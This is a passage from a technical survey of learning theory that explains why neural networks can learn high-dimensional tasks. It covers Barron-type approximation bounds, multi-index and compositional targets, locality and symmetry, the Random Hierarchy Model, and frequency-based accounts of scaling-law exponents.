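If C_f is finite, some network with H units approximates f on a bounded region with a squared error of order C_f²/H. The dependence on H is the same for every input dimension.

An averaging argument explains the result. The Fourier representation expresses f as a constant plus an average of single units whose outputs have size of order C_f. If we draw H of these units at random and average their outputs, the squared error is on average of order C_f²/H, as for any average of H independent measurements. At least one choice of H units must have an error no larger than this average, and those units form the required network.

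Barron also proved a lower bound for methods that fix H functions in advance and adjust only the weights in their sum. For the same class of targets, the worst-case squared error of these methods is at least of order H^(-2/d). For d = 3,072, halving the error could take 2^1,536 times as many fixed functions, but only twice as many adjustable units.

This result counts units and not examples. Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the error from estimating the weights, which is of order (Hd/n) log n. With the best choice of H, the total squared error is of order

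C_f × √((d/n) log n).

For d = 3,072 and C_f = 1, and ignoring other constants, this is about 0.21 after a million examples and 0.008 after a billion. The exponent is close to 0.5, and the dimension appears only as a factor.

The main weakness of the theorem is that C_f can grow exponentially with d, so the curse of dimensionality can enter through this constant instead of the exponent. Suppose the target is a sum of N waves of equal strength and has an average square of about one. Each wave then has an amplitude of order N^(-1/2), so the amplitudes add up to about N^(1/2), and C_f is at least that large if every frequency is at least one. With N = 2^d waves, C_f is at least about 2^(d/2), and the number of examples needed for a fixed error grows as C_f², or 2^d.

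Some functions of many variables have a small C_f. A Gaussian hill of width one in 3,072 dimensions has a C_f of about 55, the square root of the dimension. But the bumps of unknown sign from the classical lower bound must have a very large C_f, because otherwise Barron's guarantee would contradict that bound. The theorem therefore shows that networks can efficiently approximate targets with a small C_f, but it does not establish whether the relation between photographs and labels is one of them.

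### Targets with a few relevant directions

A more concrete assumption is that the target depends on the input only through r weighted sums of its coordinates:

f(x) = g(w₁·x, ..., w_r·x).

This is a multi-index model, or a single-index model if r = 1. The inputs may fill all d dimensions, but the output changes only along the r directions w₁ to w_r.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* bounds the excess loss of a one-hidden-layer network. If the target is only assumed to be smooth, the bound falls as n^(-1/(d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. If the target depends on only r unknown directions, the bound improves to √d × n^(-1/(r+3)). Halving this bound takes about 16 times as much data for r = 1, 64 times for r = 3 and 8,192 times for r = 10. This multiplier still grows exponentially, but with r instead of d.

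The improvement depends on how the method penalises the weights in the final sum. A penalty on their absolute values allows the prediction to use only a few units, and a target that consists of a single unit has a small penalty. A penalty on their squares, with the units spread over a fixed distribution, gives kernel regression. A single unit then usually has an infinite penalty, because the method can only approximate it by combining many others. The first penalty is computationally demanding, since each step requires a search for the best new unit among infinitely many. The paper does not identify an algorithm that is guaranteed to do this in polynomial time without needing exponentially many examples.

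### What it costs to find a direction

Practical training starts with random units and changes them gradually by gradient descent, rather than searching for the best unit. A rough calculation shows how many examples this takes for a single-index target g(w·x), if the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and training uses each example once.

A unit starts with a random direction u, whose overlap with the true direction, q = u·w, is about 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072. Training has to raise q to nearly 1. Let p be the lowest nonzero degree in the Hermite expansion of g. While q is small, the correlation between the unit's output and the target is of order q^p, so a step of size η raises q by about η × q^(p-1) on average.

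Each step also adds noise in the other directions, with a squared length of about η²d. Scaling the unit's direction back to length one then shrinks q by about η²dq/2. The gain exceeds this loss only if η is below roughly q^(p-2)/d. At that step size, doubling the overlap q takes about d/q^(2p-4) examples, so the first doubling, from q = 1/√d, takes about d^(p-1). For p = 2, each doubling takes about d examples and the total is about d log d. For p = 1, the total is about d.

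The table compares these sample requirements with the d^p/p! examples that kernel regression needs for features of the same degree when the variance is equal in all directions. Constants are set to one.

| Lowest degree p | Example of g(z) | Gradient training, d = 3,072 | Kernel regression, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | z² - 1 | 25,000 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | z³ - 3z | 9.4 million | 4.8 billion |
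| 4 | z⁴ - 6z² + 3 | 29 billion | 3.7 trillion |

The advantage is greatest when g has a linear part as well as parts of higher degree. The linear part leads the unit to the right direction after about d examples, and the remaining problem is one-dimensional. A kernel method, by contrast, needs additional examples for each degree. When p is 3 or more, the initial search for the direction can take more examples than the rest of training, though training on the same examples repeatedly can reduce this number. Karkada and colleagues note that earlier studies of single- and multi-index models also found that polynomials of higher degree need more examples or more gradient steps.

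On real images, some directions are much easier to find than others. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks on polynomial targets built from CIFAR-5m images, in a regime where the features change during training. The training time grew as λ^(-1/2), where λ is the eigenvalue from their kernel recipe. A linear target along a direction with a hundredth of the variance should therefore take ten times as long to learn, and a cubic one a thousand times as long. These networks learned targets in the order that fixed-feature theory predicts, even though their features changed.

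### Many directions of unequal weight

When the target depends on one hidden direction, the error stays flat until the network learns that direction and then drops, so it does not follow a power law. A power law can arise if the target depends on many directions with a hierarchy of weights.

Suppose the target is a sum of single-index functions along perpendicular directions, and the power in the jth function falls as j^(-a). Suppose also that the network learns each function independently of the others. A weaker function pulls less strongly on the units, and its cost in examples is inversely proportional to its power. By the argument above, the jth direction takes about d^(p-1) × j^a examples for p of 3 or more, if the step size suits the weakest direction to be learned. After n examples, the network has found about

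J = (n/d^(p-1))^(1/a)

directions. The remaining error is the power beyond J, which is of order J^(-(a-1)), so the data exponent is (a - 1)/a.

The network still learns each direction abruptly, but the sum of many such drops looks smooth. The input dimension delays the start of the decline by a factor of d^(p-1) without changing its slope. An exponent of 0.35 requires a = 1.54. As with fixed features, the measured exponent follows from an assumed power law in the target, but the same value of a gives a different exponent because each feature takes a different number of samples to learn. The assumption that the directions do not interfere is also strong, since real features overlap.

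### Smoothness that differs by direction

A target need not ignore most directions completely. Suzuki and Nitanda, in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, let the number of derivatives sᵢ differ between directions. For noisy outputs, they prove that the squared error of a suitable deep network falls with the exponent

2 / (2 + 1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + ... + 1/s_d),

up to logarithms, and that no method can guarantee a better one. If all the sᵢ equal s, the sum is d/s and the formula reduces to Stone's exponent. If most of the sᵢ are very large, their terms almost vanish and d has little effect.

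Thousands of slightly relevant directions can lower the exponent as much as a few hundred important ones, so the target has to be almost constant along nearly all of them. For example, if a target on 3,072 inputs has one derivative in two directions and ten in each of the others, the reciprocals of the derivative counts, summed over all directions, come to 309 and the exponent is only 0.006. With 10,000 derivatives in each of the other directions, the sum is 2.3 and the exponent rises to 0.46.

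This result still holds when every pixel has a little noise, as long as the target hardly changes in the directions of the noise. Guarantees that require the data to lie exactly on a manifold do not cover this case. The smooth directions do not have to line up with the coordinates, because the first layer of a network can rotate the input.

Kernel regression cannot adapt in this way. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Suzuki and Nitanda call such methods linear estimators and proved a limit that applies to all of them. In one example, the target varies along a single unknown direction, and its roughness may be concentrated in a few places. As d grows, the best guaranteed exponent of a linear estimator approaches 0.5. When the target has two derivatives, the deep network reaches an exponent of 0.8 for every d.

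Hayakawa and Suzuki, in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, trace this gap to a general property of linear estimators. A linear estimator's worst-case error on a class of targets is the same as on the larger class that also contains all averages of those targets. An average of many single-direction functions can be very complicated, and the worst-case error is no lower when every target is just one such function. For piecewise constant targets, the error of linear estimators falls no faster than n^(-1/2), while that of deep networks falls at close to n^(-1).

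Both comparisons assume that training finds the network with the lowest error in its class. They also do little to explain the measured learning curves, because the weaker method's exponent of 0.5 is already higher than most exponents measured on images and text. The gap between the two guarantees therefore cannot explain why those tasks are learnable.

### Directions in pixel space

The main objection to this view is that a few directions in pixel space describe "contains a dog" poorly. If the label depended on only ten weighted sums of the 3,072 pixel values, we could adjust a photograph of a cat until its ten sums matched those of a photograph of a dog. The other 3,062 dimensions of the image would still come from the cat, yet its label would have to be "dog". Moving a dog sideways also leaves the label the same, but it changes each photograph along a different direction, so no fixed set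 of weighted sums captures this invariance.

The measurements on CIFAR-10 also indicate that many kernel features matter for this task. If the labels' power fell with a = 1.07 from the first feature onwards, about half of it would lie beyond the first 10,000 features.

One reply is that the relevant features may be few but nonlinear. A network could compute them in its early layers and combine them in later ones. Suzuki and Nitanda model this case by treating the target as a composition of functions, each of which can be smoother in some directions than in others. Deep networks again reach essentially the best possible rate for such targets.

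Every target depends on one nonlinear feature, namely itself, so this reply is informative only if each function in the chain is easy to learn. In Suzuki and Nitanda's result, the hardest function in the chain determines the exponent, and roughness in later functions can lower it further. If the first function depends on all 3,072 pixel values and has only ordinary smoothness, the exponent is no better than Stone's.

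## The view that locality, symmetry and hierarchy make the task learnable

Photographs have structure that a learner could use even if no small set of directions in pixel space determines the label. The label "dog" still applies when the dog moves sideways in the image, small patches of pixels carry much of the information about the label, and large objects consist of smaller parts.

### Symmetry

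If the target gives the same output for an image and all its shifted copies, one labelled image also provides the correct label for every shifted copy. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 shifts if pixels that leave on one side return on the other, so a learner that uses this invariance has in effect 1,024 times as many examples. The shifts form a group, which means that combining or undoing them gives another shift.

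Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, proved that this simple count is right for kernel regression when n is large. They made a kernel invariant by averaging the similarity of two inputs over all transformations in the group. The invariant kernel keeps only those polynomial features of an ordinary kernel on the sphere that the group leaves unchanged. At high degrees these make up a fraction of about 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of transformations in the group, so the invariant kernel needs about 1/|G| as many examples to reach the same accuracy. At low degrees the fraction can be larger, so the full gain appears only when n is large. Apart from constants, no method can guarantee a larger gain from a finite group.

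A 1,024-fold increase in sample size is far too small to overcome the classical rate. At Stone's exponent of 0.00065 for a Lipschitz target on the small colour image, it lowers the squared error by only 0.45 per cent. If some other property of the task has already raised the exponent to the ImageNet value of 0.35, the same increase lowers the error elevenfold.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, found the best possible rate for targets that are unchanged by a continuous group of transformations, such as rotations by any angle. Inputs that differ only by a transformation count as a single point, so a group with g dimensions can reduce the dimension in the exponent from k to k - g. The gain is modest for photographs. If ImageNet has 26 intrinsic dimensions and four of them are the position, size and angle of the object,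 removing those four raises 4/k from 0.15 to 0.18.

Symmetries are more exact in molecules than in photographs, because rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compares networks that predict these forces and have rotational and permutation symmetry built in to varying degrees. The data exponent differed clearly between the architectures. A finite symmetry group, such as the permutations of atoms, should change only the constant in front of the power law. Rotations remove just three dimensions, which would hardly change the exponent for a large molecule. Other differences between the architectures may therefore contribute to the difference in exponents.

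### Small deformations

A picture of a dog also keeps its label when the outline stretches slightly, and there are far more small deformations than shifts. Bietti and colleagues modelled these deformations as rearrangements of a line of d pixels that roughly preserve the distances between pixels. Their smallest useful set contains at least 1.714^d rearrangements. For d = 1,024, that is more than 10^239, compared with 1,024 shifts. They proved that tolerance of these rearrangements can multiply the effective number of examples by a factor exponential in d.

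Even with this gain, the exponent is still of order 1/d if the target is only Lipschitz. With an exponent of about 2/d, multiplying n by 1.714^d divides the squared error by about 1.714², or 2.9, for any d. Halving the error again still requires multiplying n by the same factor as it would without the gain. The rearrangements are also only a rough model of deformation, since they resemble local shuffling of pixels more than smooth stretching.

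Trained networks acquire some tolerance of smooth deformations. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared how strongly a network responds to smooth deformations and to generic transformations. The ratio of the first response to the second starts near one and falls by several orders of magnitude as state-of-the-art architectures train. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was about 0.2 times the square root of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2 per cent. The response to deformations alone did not correlate strongly with the error. These measurements do not establish that the tolerance causes the low error, because a better architecture could produce both.

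### Locality

Bietti and colleagues concluded that efficient learning probably needs more structure, such as local connections or a hierarchy. Convolutional networks have local connections, since each unit in the first layer receives only a small patch of the image. They also share weights, applying the same filter at every position. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) separated the effects of locality and weight sharing.

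Their target is a sum of random functions, each of which takes a patch of t neighbouring coordinates. The learner, or student, is kernel regression with a kernel built from patches of w coordinates, where w is the filter size. The inputs fill all d dimensions. If w is at least t and the patch functions have s derivatives, the squared error falls with an exponent of about

2s/w,

unless the kernel itself limits the rate. This is the exponent that Spigler and colleagues found for ordinary kernels, with the filter size w in place of the input dimension d.

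The argument for ordinary kernels also applies here, because each wave the student has to learn now depends on only w coordinates. Adding patches increases the total number of waves but does not change the exponent of n.

A student without weight sharing has to learn the same function separately at every position. This multiplies the number of examples it needs by the number of patches but leaves the exponent unchanged. Weight sharing therefore reduces the number of examples only by a factor equal to the size of the group of shifts, whereas locality replaces d with w in the exponent.

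The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from physics, but simulations agreed with it from a few hundred examples on. For rough targets, the exponent was 1/w regardless of the input dimension d. The exponent depended on d when the filter covered the whole input, and the error stopped falling when the filter was smaller than the target's patches. On CIFAR-10, local kernels with smaller filters also had steeper learning curves.

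The exponent depends on the student's filter size and not on the target's patch size, because a kernel cannot adapt to a target that uses only part of each patch. Real patches are also fairly high-dimensional. A 5 by 5 patch in three colours has 75 inputs, so with s = 1 the exponent is 0.027. This is about 40 times the value for the whole image, but an exponent of 0.35 would still require 13 derivatives.

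Locality can make a task easy even when the data have many intrinsic dimensions. Favero and colleagues consider images that contain M small features that can each appear anywhere. Each feature has a horizontal and a vertical position, so the images form a 2M-dimensional set. They expect a convolutional network with large enough filters to learn at a rate that does not depend on M, and a fully connected network to do badly when M is large.

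A sum over patches cannot represent a label that depends on the relationship between distant patches. It would give the same score to a face and a jumble of the same eyes, nose and mouth. To tell them apart, a network has to combine the patches in later layers.

### Trees of small functions

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied targets that combine their inputs in a tree. With eight inputs, such a target has the form

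f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

The output depends on all eight inputs, but none of the seven functions takes more than two.

For a general target with s derivatives, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(-d/s) units to keep its error below ε. A deep network with the same layout as the tree can approximate each of the tree's d - 1 two-input functions separately, using about ε^(-2/s) units for each. For d = 1,024, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, with constants set to one, the deep network needs 102,300 units and the shallow one 10^1,024.

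The proof also has to limit how errors grow as they move up the tree. If each function can double an error in its inputs, the ten levels of a tree with 1,024 inputs can multiply it by about a thousand, but this factor grows only as a power of d. The network can have extra connections as long as it includes all of the tree's. Poggio and colleagues conclude that locality matters more than weight sharing, and Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart later reached the same conclusion for learning curves.

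These results concern the size of the network. Schmidt-Hieber derived the corresponding rate for learning from noisy examples. Suppose the target is a chain of stages, and each function in stage i takes at most tᵢ inputs and has sᵢ derivatives, with sᵢ at least 1. The squared error of a suitable deep network then falls, up to logarithmic factors, as the slowest of the rates

n^(-2sᵢ/(2sᵢ + tᵢ)).

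Each stage thus has Stone's rate for its own number of inputs, and the hardest stage determines the exponent. For a binary tree, no method can guarantee a better exponent. With 1,024 inputs and Lipschitz functions, the rates are as follows:

| Target | Most inputs to any one function | Exponent of the squared error | Growth in data that halves the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Lipschitz function | 1,024 | 0.002 | 3 × 10^154 |
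| Tree with one 20-input function | 20 | 0.09 | 2,048 |
| Binary tree | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

A function of many inputs does not lower the exponent if it is smooth enough. A sum of 1,024 one-input Lipschitz functions includes an addition with 1,024 inputs, but addition has unlimited derivatives, so the exponent is that of the one-input functions, 2/3. Roughness late in the chain lowers the exponent. For example, taking the square root of a two-input Lipschitz function that can reach zero halves its effective number of derivatives, so the exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

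Schmidt-Hieber also proved that a standard method with fixed features cannot use this structure. The method adds up wavelets, which are short waves at fixed positions and scales. If the target is a Lipschitz function of the sum of 1,024 inputs, the wavelet method's guaranteed exponent is at most 0.002, compared with 2/3 for deep networks.

The theorem assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible training loss and that most of the network's parameters are zero. For the binary tree and a million examples, about 14,000 parameters would be non-zero, ignoring constants. The constants in the error bound also depend on d, and Schmidt-Hieber suspects they may be large, since deep learning tends to outperform other methods only on large samples.

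### Larger networks and nearly linear features

Modern networks usually have more parameters than training examples, and few of their parameters are zero. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, therefore limit the size of the weights rather than their number. For each layer, they take the square root of the sum of squared weights, with a small adjustment, and they limit the product of these values across all layers. The network can then be arbitrarily wide.

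For a binary tree of Lipschitz functions, their guaranteed exponent is

1/(6 log₂ d + 2),

which is 0.016 for d = 1,024. This is about eight times the exponent without the tree, but only a thirtieth of Schmidt-Hieber's. Halving the guaranteed error takes 2^62, or about 5 × 10^18, times the data. For any fixed error, the number of examples now grows only as a power of d, so the bound avoids the curse of dimensionality in the formal sense. It is still much too weak to account for a measured learning curve, and Huang and colleagues do not know whether it can be improved.

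Hammond (2026), in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, asks when a single composition makes learning easier. The targets have the form g(Ax + c(x)), where A computes k weighted sums of the inputs, c adds a nonlinear correction and g is a smooth function of the resulting k features. With no correction, this is the multi-index model. When the correction is small, the class is about as complex as the class of smooth functions of k inputs, apart from the added complexity of estimating the weights in A. When the correction is large, a term that depends on d dominates, and Hammond proves that this term reflects real complexity in the class.

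If the inputs lie in a thin tube around a k-dimensional manifold and the target depends only on the nearest point of the manifold, the size of the necessary correction is proportional to the manifold's curvature. For inputs near a circle, Hammond proves that the error cannot fall below a fixed level if the model allows too small a correction. The complexity bound also requires the correction to have more than d/2 derivatives, which is over 1,500 for the small colour image. The bound therefore concerns compositions whose inner function is simple, and writing a target as a composition brings no benefit by itself.

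### The Random Hierarchy Model

Smooth functions of two numbers are a poor description of words or of parts of objects. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced a model with symbols instead, the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates inputs from class labels much as a grammar generates sentences. A small version with eight classes and eight symbols at each level works like this:

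1. Pick one of the eight classes.
2. Replace the class with a pair of symbols. Each class has eight rules, each giving a different pair, and the model picks one at random.
3. Replace each of the two symbols with a pair of lower-level symbols in the same way, which gives four symbols.
4. Replace each of the four symbols with a pair once more. The resulting eight symbols are the input, and the learner has to recover the class.

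The rules are chosen at random and stay fixed for the whole task. No pair can stand for two different symbols, so the input always determines the class. Eight pairs stand for each symbol, and Cagnetta and colleagues call these pairs synonyms. In general, there are n_c classes, m synonyms for each symbol and L levels of rules. With two-way branching, the input has d = 2^L symbols.

Generating an input in the small version takes one choice of class and seven choices of rule, so there are 8 × 8^7 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This equals the number of possible strings of eight symbols, so the data fill the entire input space. The class depends on all eight positions, and changing one symbol can change it. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that neither low intrinsic dimension, nor smoothness, nor a few relevant directions can make such a task learnable.

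They trained networks on many tasks of this kind and recorded how many examples it took to bring the error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Networks with more than L layers needed about

n_c × m^L

examples, regardless of the number of symbols in the vocabulary. The small version has n_c = m = 8 and L = 3, which gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

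The difference grows quickly with depth. The table keeps eight classes, eight symbols and eight synonyms:

| Levels L | Input symbols d | Examples needed | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.6 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^924 |

Each extra level doubles the input length d and multiplies the number of examples needed by m = 8, so it grows as d³. For a general number of synonyms m, it grows as d to the power log₂ m. This is polynomial in d, while the number of possible inputs is exponential in d.

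### Finding synonyms by counting

A learner can find the synonyms by counting how often each pair of symbols occurs in each class. A pair at the start of the input affects the class only through the higher-level symbol it stands for, so synonyms occur equally often in each class. The rules are random, so each higher-level symbol is more common in some classes than in others, and pairs that are not synonyms usually have different class frequencies. The learner can group pairs with the same frequencies and replace each group with one symbol. The input then has four symbols instead of eight, and two more rounds reduce it to the class.

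The required number of examples is the number at which the sampling noise falls to the size of these differences. In the small version, three choices of rule lead from each class to the first pair, which gives 8³ = 512 possible paths. There are 64 pairs, so about eight paths lead to each one, with a random variation of about √8. A pair's frequency therefore varies between classes by about 1/√8, or 35 per cent. In a sample of 4,096 examples, each of the 512 combinations of class and pair occurs about eight times, so the sampling noise is also about 35 per cent. In smaller samples the noise is larger than the differences. The same calculation with general values gives n = n_c × m^L.

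Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether networks use the synonyms by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring the change in the hidden layers. The layers stopped responding to the swaps at about the sample size at which the test error fell. In a network trained on the small version, this happened for all three levels of synonyms at once, with higher-level synonyms becoming interchangeable in later layers. They also proved that a simplified network that receives a single patch can find the lowest-level synonyms in one step of gradient descent from about n_c × m^L examples.

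To make a rough estimate for CIFAR-10, they use ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. The formula then gives 1,250 to 33,750 examples, which they find comparable to what modern networks need. The agreement is weak evidence, because they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms as reasonable values and did not measure them. With four levels, the range would be 6,250 to 506,250.

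The model shows how a task with enormously many possible inputs can be learnable, but it does not produce the measured exponents. The error on one such task stays near chance and then drops sharply at around n_c × m^L training examples, whereas a power law declines steadily. Theories of the exponents in language need further assumptions about the statistics of text.

### Hierarchy in real images and text

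Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise, can be used to look for a hierarchy in real data. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added a controlled amount of noise to ImageNet photographs and removed it with a diffusion model. With a little noise, only details changed. Beyond a threshold, the new image usually showed a different class of object but could still contain details of the original. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears.

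To measure this effect, they passed 10,000 original photographs and their regenerated versions through an image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. Similarity in the output layer dropped sharply at about half the maximum noising time, while similarity in the early layers, which respond to local details, fell smoothly. At longer noising times, the originals and regenerated versions were most similar in the early layers.

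The Random Hierarchy Model predicts this pattern. Its rules are known, so Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart could calculate the best possible reconstruction exactly. In a deep tree, the chance of recovering the class drops abruptly at a certain noise level, whereas the chance of recovering low-level symbols changes gradually. Simpler models in which each class is a separate cluster of points also have an abrupt change of class. According to the same paper, they do not reproduce the survival of low-level details, so that survival is better evidence for a hierarchy than the abrupt change is.

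A second prediction is that the input changes in large blocks near the threshold and in smaller blocks with more or less noise, because when a high-level symbol changes, all the symbols below it may have to change too. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, using Wikipedia text, where the noise consists of hiding words, and ImageNet images. In text, changes were correlated over the longest distance at an intermediate noise level. The image results agreed qualitatively with the prediction.

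This is fairly direct evidence that real images and text have features at several levels. But the experiments depend on what a trained diffusion model has learned about the data, and they do not measure the number of levels or synonyms, so they cannot confirm the sample size n_c × m^L for real tasks. Favero also shows that diffusion models can learn such grammars from a number of examples polynomial in d.

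### Whether compositional structure is too common to explain anything

Huang and colleagues note that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of functions with few inputs. A processor, for example, builds every calculation from gates that mostly take two inputs. If almost any task of practical interest is compositional, compositionality may seem too common to explain why networks learn some tasks and not others.

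Compositional structure excludes most of the functions in the classical lower bound, because they have no short description. A circuit with N gates takes only about N log N bits to describe, so a learner with unlimited computing time could find it from a number of examples roughly proportional to N log N. Efficient computability can therefore explain why a sample of realistic size contains enough information, but not why training can extract it. For example, a good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but its output is meant to look random to anyone without it.

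Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether a task needs more than a hierarchical structure to be learnable. They kept the tree of the Random Hierarchy Model but chose the rules so that every short string was equally common in every class. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, the task becomes parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Each step combines only two inputs, but no incomplete set of the digits helps predict the answer. Deep convolutional networks whose layout matched the tree did little better than guessing on these tasks, especially with more than two symbols, even after training on over 90 per cent of all possible inputs.

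To be learnable, the Random Hierarchy Model therefore needs both compositional structure and small parts of the input that carry some information about the label on their own. Photographs plausibly meet the second condition, since a patch of spotted fur is more common in pictures of leopards than in pictures of cars.

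## The view that learning curves inherit power laws in the data

In the Random Hierarchy Model, all the rules are equally common and the error on a task drops suddenly. In English text, by contrast, the most frequent word occurs about twice as often as the second and about three times as often as the third, a power law known as Zipf's law. Facts and skills presumably differ in frequency too. If a model learns the common ones early and the rare ones late, its error may follow a power law because the frequencies do.

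### Items seen and unseen

Marcus Hutter worked out the simplest case in *Learning Curve Theory*, where the learner is a lookup table. Each example pairs an item, such as a word, with that item's fixed label. The table returns the right label for every item it has stored and fails on all others. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the total probability of the items that have not yet appeared.

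Suppose item i has a probability proportional to i^(-(1+a)), with a greater than 0. Items much more likely than 1/n have almost certainly appeared after n examples, and items much less likely than 1/n almost certainly have not. The boundary lies where i^(-(1+a)) is about 1/n, which is at rank

r ≈ n^(1/(1+a)).

The items beyond rank r have a total probability of order r^(-a). Substituting the boundary for r shows that the unseen share falls as

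n^(-a/(1+a)).

For a = 1, the exponent is 1/2. If item i has probability 1/(i(i+1)), which is close to i^(-2) and sums to one, the items beyond rank r have a total probability of 1/(r+1). After 10,000 examples the boundary is at rank 100, so the error is roughly 1/101, or 0.0099. Hutter's more careful sum, which allows for items near the boundary that may or may not have appeared, gives 0.886/√n, or 0.0089. After a million examples the boundary is at rank 1,000 and the same sum gives an error of 0.00089.

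This calculation depends only on the frequencies, so the input dimension d does not appear in it. But a lookup table recognises only exact repeats, and photographs and long passages almost never repeat. Hutter points out that the result would still hold approximately if the inputs fell into fixed cells of equivalent inputs. A real learner has to find these cells from the data, and the cells may become finer as n grows, which would change the exponent. The model gives a reason for the value of the exponent but does not explain how a network comes to treat two different photographs as the same item.

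A small exponent requires a heavy tail of rare items. If there are finitely many equally likely items, the error falls exponentially. If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, and with an even thinner tail it is still of order 1/n at infinitely many sample sizes. Random label errors add a term of order 1/n to the squared loss, but this term shrinks faster than the main one, so the exponent stays the same.

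Words do not work well as the items. In the first 20,469 words of one book, Hutter found frequencies close to Zipf's law with the parameter a near 0, which would put the learning-curve exponent near 0 too. The error fell roughly as a power law for a while, but only because a finite text has a finite vocabulary, and it later fell faster as the unseen words ran out. The ImageNet exponent of 0.35 corresponds to a = 0.54, and Kaplan's 0.095 for text corresponds to a = 0.105, so the units behind these curves would need a steeper frequency distribution than words have.

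### Skills as units

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the units are pieces of knowledge or skills, such as continuing a numbered list, which it calls quanta. It assumes that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the kth quantum helps with a share of examples proportional to k^(-(1+a)).

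A network learns a quantum once the training set contains a threshold number of examples that use it. Hutter's table needs only one example, but a higher threshold moves the boundary between learned and unlearned quanta by only a constant factor, so the data exponent is again a/(1+a). The model also covers networks with too few parameters to hold every quantum. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with M parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to M, and the excess loss falls as M^(-a). Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, likewise derive a power law in model width from Zipf-distributed tokens, and it matches measurements on two text collections well.

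The model therefore ties the two exponents together, so it can be tested without knowing what the quanta are. Hoffmann's original Chinchilla fit has a model-size exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.34/1.34 = 0.25. The fitted data exponent was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues counted this as slightly in their favour, though they found the published exponents too messy overall to decide the matter. The later, corrected fit has a model-size exponent of 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.37. This supports equal exponents better than it supports the predicted relation.

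Michaud and colleagues also built an artificial task that satisfies their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, and each input contains a marker for one subtask and a string of 100 bits. The network has to decide whether the number of ones among three of the bits is odd or even, and each subtask uses its own three bits. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with a = 0.4. On any one subtask, the error stays near chance level and then drops suddenly, but the average error over all 500 falls smoothly. This is good evidence that a smooth learning curve can consist of many sudden improvements.

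The exponents matched the predictions less well. The number of subtasks learned grew with n about as predicted, but for small a the loss fell substantially faster than n^(-a/(1+a)), which Michaud and colleagues attribute to stopping the training early. When they used each example once and measured loss against training steps, the exponent was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks in fewer steps than their rarity implied. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which networks learn skills one after another and the exponents for steps and model size are equal.

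### Looking for the units in a language model

The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, as their theory requires, but on most tokens it dropped at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta at once. They also concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

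To find the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted well. For each token they computed the gradient, which gives how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the model probably uses the same internal mechanism to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continue a sequence.

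If quanta follow the assumed power law, a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of -(1+a). The Pythia models' loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, so the expected slope was -1.08. The measured slope was -1.24, with an uncertainty that Michaud and colleagues put at 0.2 or more. An error of ±0.2 puts a between 0.04 and 0.44 and the data exponent between 0.04 and 0.31. About half of the published estimates for language fall within that range, so the agreement is weak evidence for the assumed power law.

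The method also fails on the artificial task, where it gave a slope of about -1.1 instead of the true -1.4. The choice of tokens is another problem. More data improves a model by letting it learn new quanta, but the groups came from tokens that the smallest model had already mastered.

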